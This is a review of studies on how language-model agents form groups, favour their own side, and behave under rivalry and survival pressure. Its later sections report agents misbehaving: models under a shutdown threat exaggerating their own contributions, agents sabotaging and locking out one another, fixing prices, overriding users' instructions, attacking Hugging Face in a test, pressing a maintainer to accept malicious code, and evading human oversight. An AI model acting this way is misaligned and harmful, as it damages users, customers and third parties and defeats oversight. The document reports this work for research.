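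Diplomacy is the only game in the table that combines overlapping agreements with the threat of attack. France can promise England peace in the north and Italy peace in the south, even if England and Italy have no agreement with each other. But the promise-breaking rates combine all of a model's promises, whether it had one ally or four, so we can't tell from them whether a model with more allies was less reliable, or whether its other allies punished it for a breach. Cohen's model, which allows both exclusive and overlapping coalitions, comes closest to a direct comparison, but it includes no attacks.

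None of these experiments compares the two structures directly, but Diplomacy could be adapted to do so. In half the games, each power could send private messages to only one other power per game year, while in the rest it could write to anyone. Every power would need the same total number of messages in both versions, so that those with several partners didn't get to talk more. Researchers could then compare how many promises the models kept, how many powers survived, and how evenly they shared the board. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of a full game between small models at about $1, so a hundred games under each rule would cost about $200.

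## How rivalry between groups changes language-model agents

In Cai and Kimya's model, fear of a rival bloc stops the members of each bloc from fighting one another. In Hiller's, coercion leaves no agent with friends on both sides of a conflict. If language-model agents react to rivals the same way, an outside threat would strengthen exclusive blocs and weaken the ties between groups that overlapping coalitions depend on. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by making agents compete in teams, telling them that another group threatens them, and letting another group rob them.

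### A tournament between two teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the theory that repeated dealings and competition between groups together reliably sustain human cooperation, though neither does so alone.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompts called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the models would not just repeat what they had learned about the game in training.

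Each tournament had six agents running on the same model. A match could last many rounds, but either player could end it early. The three conditions differed in which agents played each other and in the goal given in the prompt.

- **Repeated interaction:** there were no teams. Every agent played every other, for 15 matches in all, and aimed for the highest personal score.
- **Group competition:** the agents formed two teams of three and played only the other team, for nine matches. They aimed for the highest team score.
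- **Both combined:** the agents played teammates as well as rivals, for 15 matches, and aimed for both the highest team score and the highest personal score.

Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times with each of three small open models. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Rounds counted | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
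| Qwen3 | All | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | First of each match | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | All | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | First of each match | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito | All | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito | First of each match | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals, but it also did worst on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it did not understand the game. In the combined condition, agents cooperated more with teammates than with rivals. The gap was largest for Phi-4 and smallest for Cogito.

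The agents therefore favoured their own side, but the scoring gave them a reason to do so even without a rival. Two teammates who both cooperate add 6 points to their team's score. If one defects they add 5, and if both defect they add 2. So cooperating with a teammate raises the team's score whatever the teammate does. Against a rival, defecting always earns the team more. Separating the effect of rivalry from the effect of a shared score would require a fourth condition in the tournament, in which a team has a shared score but no opponent.

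The overall rates are also hard to compare, because two of each agent's five opponents were teammates in the combined condition and none were in the group competition condition. If all matches were equally long and Phi-4 cooperated with rivals 13 percent of the time in both conditions, cooperating with teammates 88 percent of the time would bring its overall rate in the combined condition to 43 percent. Its overall cooperation could therefore have risen without any change in how it treated rivals.

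Tonini and Galke emphasize first rounds, when the prompt hid the opponent's name and team. But an agent in the combined condition had a 40% chance of facing a teammate. If it expected the opponent to defect, cooperating would gain its team 3 points against a teammate and lose it only 1 against a rival. The average gain would be 0.6 points, so cooperating with an unidentified opponent could make sense for the team.

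### Feeling threatened and being attacked

The rival team in that tournament could not harm anyone. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, made agents believe they were in danger. Their simulated town had 25 agents with jobs, homes and personalities, split at random into groups of 12 and 13. The researchers repeatedly edited each agent's perceptions and memories to include statements about whether the other group threatened its safety and resources (realistic threat) and whether it threatened its values and traditions (symbolic threat). They ran each of the four combinations 10 times, for three simulated days per run.

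Agents under a realistic threat committed more hostile acts against the other group. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for realistic threat was 0.33, about twice the 0.16 for symbolic threat, meaning a threat to values. Symbolic threat added almost no hostility when a realistic threat was already present. Both threats also made agents more biased towards their own group, but symbolic threat had the larger coefficient for this bias, at 0.39 against 0.28.

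The two groups still dealt with each other. Across the 40 runs, about 50 percent of interactions were between agents from different groups, close to the 52 percent that random pairing would have produced. When agents had more peaceful contact with the other group in one hour, they committed fewer hostile acts in the next. This fits Deutsch and Singer's view that ties across camps restrain conflict. However, the researchers did not control who had contact with whom, so the more peaceful agents may have sought more peaceful contact.

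Another 160 runs varied where the agents lived and how large the groups were. Housing the groups apart reduced the total number of hostile acts, and the majority group committed most of the remaining ones. Separation can therefore reduce conflict by giving agents fewer chances to attack, even though it also reduces the peaceful contact that might restrain them.

Other agents might show smaller effects. Abdurahman and colleagues used the model Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed the hostility or refused to produce it in early tests. In the comparison runs, they also told agents that the other group did not threaten them, instead of not mentioning threats, which may have widened the difference between the two sets of runs.

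Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied attacks instead of injected feelings. In the basic set-up, eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then read a scripted continuation in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed its group for five rounds. Afterwards, it divided ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Favouritism is the points it gave its own group's member minus the points it gave the other group's member.

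Across 15 OpenAI models, the attack had no general effect on favouritism. GPT-4o's favouritism rose by 2.4 points, while GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0. Some models already gave nothing to the other group before the attack, so their favouritism had little room to rise. Even so, the result counts against the idea that any outside attack makes agents favour their own group more.

Agents were also more willing to leave a group under attack when they could join a neutral one. With two groups, leaving meant joining the attackers, and almost no agent said it would leave. Chen then added a neutral third group and made agents give up 3 of their 10 points to move. All the agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra left the group under attack, as did 30 to 72 percent of those on several other models. Agents on some of these models had never said they would leave when there were only two groups. Between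 82 and 100 percent of the agents that left joined the neutral group. On 13 of the 15 models, no agent left when there was no attack.

This matches an assumption in Hiller's model, where agents sort neatly into blocs because they cannot be neutral. Chen's agents seemed loyal under attack when they had no neutral option, but many left once they had one. An exclusive bloc held together by an outside enemy may therefore lose members if a neutral coalition will accept them.

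Mistreatment by an agent's own group had a much more consistent effect. In another continuation, two members targeted the agent while the rest of its group went along with them. On all 15 models, the agent then reported identifying more with the other group than with its own. On 14 of them, at least 92 percent of agents paid to leave. On 12, agents also gave less to members who had not taken part, mostly keeping the points for themselves. Apologies and repayment helped restore the agent's attachment to its group, but on 14 models a public reprimand from the other members helped most. On the stronger models, the agent still gave the perpetrators almost nothing.

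### Favouritism without a threat

Agents can split into factions even when they all share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to make a joint decision, such as electing a leader with at least 75 percent of the votes. Each agent could send its vote and a message to two others per round. The agents ran on models from up to five developers, and they gained no advantage by favouring a model from the same family.

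When agents could see which model family each of the others belonged to, they formed factions along those lines in all 24 experiments, but they formed none in the 12 experiments without labels. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them to make them false, which shows that agents were not just agreeing with models that reasoned as they did. On average, groups with visible labels needed 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more text to decide than groups without them, and their success rate was 81 percent instead of 96 percent.

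Chen's experiments suggest that labels matter so much partly because agents in such tasks lose nothing by showing favouritism. When agents divided ten points between two others and could keep none, a label alone produced a median favouritism of about 6 points in the models that responded to it. This fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. With this option, what agents had seen in earlier rounds mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

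To find out why, Chen replaced the agents' real history with scripts in which each group favoured itself, everyone shared equally, or the agent's own group favoured the other one. The table shows the resulting favouritism in four of the models. A negative number means the agent favoured the other group.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured the other |
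|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied whatever their group had done, but Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group and barely copied favouritism towards its own. GPT-6 Astra almost always shared equally when it played with copies of itself, yet it showed favouritism of 5.6 after reading a history in which each group favoured itself. A population of such agents could remain open to outsiders for a long time, then become closed to them after seeing other agents do so.

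These effects depend on the prompt's wording, especially in weaker models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen therefore makes the strong claim only for the nine models in which the effect persisted under every wording.

### Whose answers agents accept

Ties across groups also help share information, as when Wayman's go-betweens carry proposals between hostile states. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether agents listen to members of another group. They gave 12 open models questions from nine sets of tasks, showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants, and measured how often a model gave up its own answer for the wrong one.

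The experiment used labels to divide participants into blue and green groups, into AI and human, or by model family. In some trials, one further participant gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three types of label. Without group labels, they adopted it 13.3 percent of the time.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Nobody gave the correct answer | Someone in the model's own group did | Someone in the other group did |
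|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models followed their own group more and the other group less. When an outsider correctly contradicted a model's own group, the model became more likely to accept its group's mistake. If an agent belongs to two coalitions and the other members of one see it as an outsider, correcting their mistake might lead them to defend it.

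The models' distrust of the other group improved their accuracy because the majority was always wrong. The same distrust could reduce accuracy when the other group is right, but Soffer and colleagues did not test that case. The effects shrank when models reasoned step by step before answering. When no other agent gave the correct answer, these models adopted their own group's mistake 8.1 percent of the time and the other group's 5.6 percent of the time. Neither figure differed reliably from the 6.7 percent rate without group labels. Agents that reason before they answer may therefore ignore less information from other groups than the table suggests.

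### Survival pressure within a group

An agent may also treat members of its own group as a threat. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, work on questions together. In the competitive version, they told each model in the prompt that only one could win and that the loser would disappear from the platform.

The threat made the work worse. Accuracy on difficult search questions fell from 24 to 20 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the factual accuracy of persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and that of research proposals from 0.28 to 0.10. The models exaggerated their own contributions and attacked those of others. In the essay task, the share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 14.7 to 80.7 percent. A neutral judge that commented on each round reduced the hostility and made the essays and proposals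 more factual, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 10 percent.

This evidence concerns rivalry between individuals, since the models had no teams to defend, but it still matters for an exclusive bloc that disciplines its members by expelling them. Ma and colleagues threatened whichever agent lost the debate, even if it had worked honestly. If a bloc expelled only members that broke their promises, the others would have less reason to undermine one another.

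*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) cites that study as a warning about survival pressure, but also cites work by Dai and colleagues in which such pressure led to more cooperation. In the paper's own simulation, five small models used energy whenever they wrote text and regained it by answering questions. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working until another agent donated some. Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total, and ran each version five times.

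Agents never donated energy when they pursued their own, but often did when they pursued the group's total, mostly to revive the two largest models, which used energy fastest. The donations kept those two active for longer but caused two of the smaller models to run out of energy in some runs. Donating therefore spread activity more evenly but hardly increased it. The five agents were active for a combined average of 112 rounds per run, out of a possible 150, compared with 109 when they were selfish. Survival pressure alone did not turn these agents against each other. In a version that let agents sabotage jobs, only one of the five ever did so, four times in total, and only when agents were selfish.

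### Agents in two groups at once

None of these experiments puts an agent in two groups at once, so they don't test whether an agent that belongs to both would reduce conflict or face pressure from both sides. The closest design is in *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), where an agent meets members of its own group and another group, learns which of them agree with it on an issue, and chooses two to work with or have coffee with. An agent can therefore share a group with one candidate and an opinion with another. But sharing an opinion doesn't give the agent partners, promises or shared earnings, as a second membership would.

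Chen's experiments show that ties between individuals can outweigh group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and a member of the other group had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider. The four smallest favoured the member of their own group. In another test, agents moved to a new group. Five models continued to reward former partners that had treated them well, but almost all the models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. An agent with links to two coalitions may therefore be able to rely on the members it knows, but not on the rest.

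Deschamps and Doise (1978) tested crossed group memberships in children. Boys and girls played pencil-and-paper games, and each sex expected to do better than the other. This bias disappeared when the experimenters also divided the children into a red and a blue team, each with both boys and girls. Later experiments with people have more often found that crossed memberships reduce bias without eliminating it. People tend to like those who share both of their groups most and those who share neither least.

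These human results may not carry over to AI agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with people in several cooperation games. People usually contribute less to a common fund as a game goes on, but only one of the twelve models did. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut human conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent, but Soffer and colleagues found that an ally from the majority's own group made no clear difference to the models they tested.

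### Groups that nobody designed

The agents in most of these experiments had little choice about their groups, unlike those in the coalition game that Guo and colleagues studied. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a Claude model that nobody had told to compete. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

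The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce among all three agents. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. Anthropic did not include an alliance of two agents against the third among the outcomes it counted, so the experiment is better evidence about truces among all the agents than about rival blocs.

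Even when the agents made peace, they could fail the people they worked for. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing language, and the losers accepted the result. The agents therefore didn't carry out the instructions of two of the three users, none of whom had a say in the contest.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private message channel, and even without direct communication they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Even a grand coalition can therefore harm people outside the game, in this case customers, and a value function that counts only the agents' earnings would record the higher prices as a gain.

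Agents can also cooperate productively without assigned roles. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. But they also used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

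Agents can behave alike without working together. Copies of one model often make the same choice independently, as when 18 of 30 agents in an Anthropic experiment gave a piece of work the same name. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, therefore look for coalitions in the agents' internal states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. For each pair of agents, they measure mutual information, or how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. They then split the agents into two groups where these links are weakest, and can split each group again to find smaller ones.

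The method recovered groups that the researchers had built into a simulation with small neural networks, and it did not group agents that behaved alike but were not linked. In another test, with a language model, the "agents" were words in a description that a single model was reading, so this test is weaker evidence about separate language-model agents. Shared instructions can also produce mutual information without any cooperation.

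The method has a more basic problem with overlapping coalitions, because every cut puts each agent on only one side. Suppose two groups of three share one member, and every pair within a group is equally strongly linked. The two agents that belong only to the first group get positive scores, the two that belong only to the second get negative scores, and the shared member gets exactly zero. Berg and colleagues group zeros with positive scores, so the shared member would appear to belong only to the first group. An investigator would have to look at the scores themselves to notice that it belongs to both.

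The largest undesigned group of agents to date formed during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Del Giudice and colleagues, citing an investigation by the evaluator METR, report that about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and tasks that nobody had planned. Together they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck on their own tasks. They came together because they needed help, without pressure from a rival group.

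Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing so, much as Chen's agents copied what their group had done. There is no evidence that any agent tried to stop the attack or report it. However, Anderson points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the misbehaviour may be due more to which agents joined the group than to how the group changed them.

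Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In some of these incidents, agents also avoided human oversight. Anderson expects groups like these to pursue more ambitious goals over time, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others. The Hugging Face attack gives this prediction only mixed support, because the group's goal was modest: it wanted the answers to its test.
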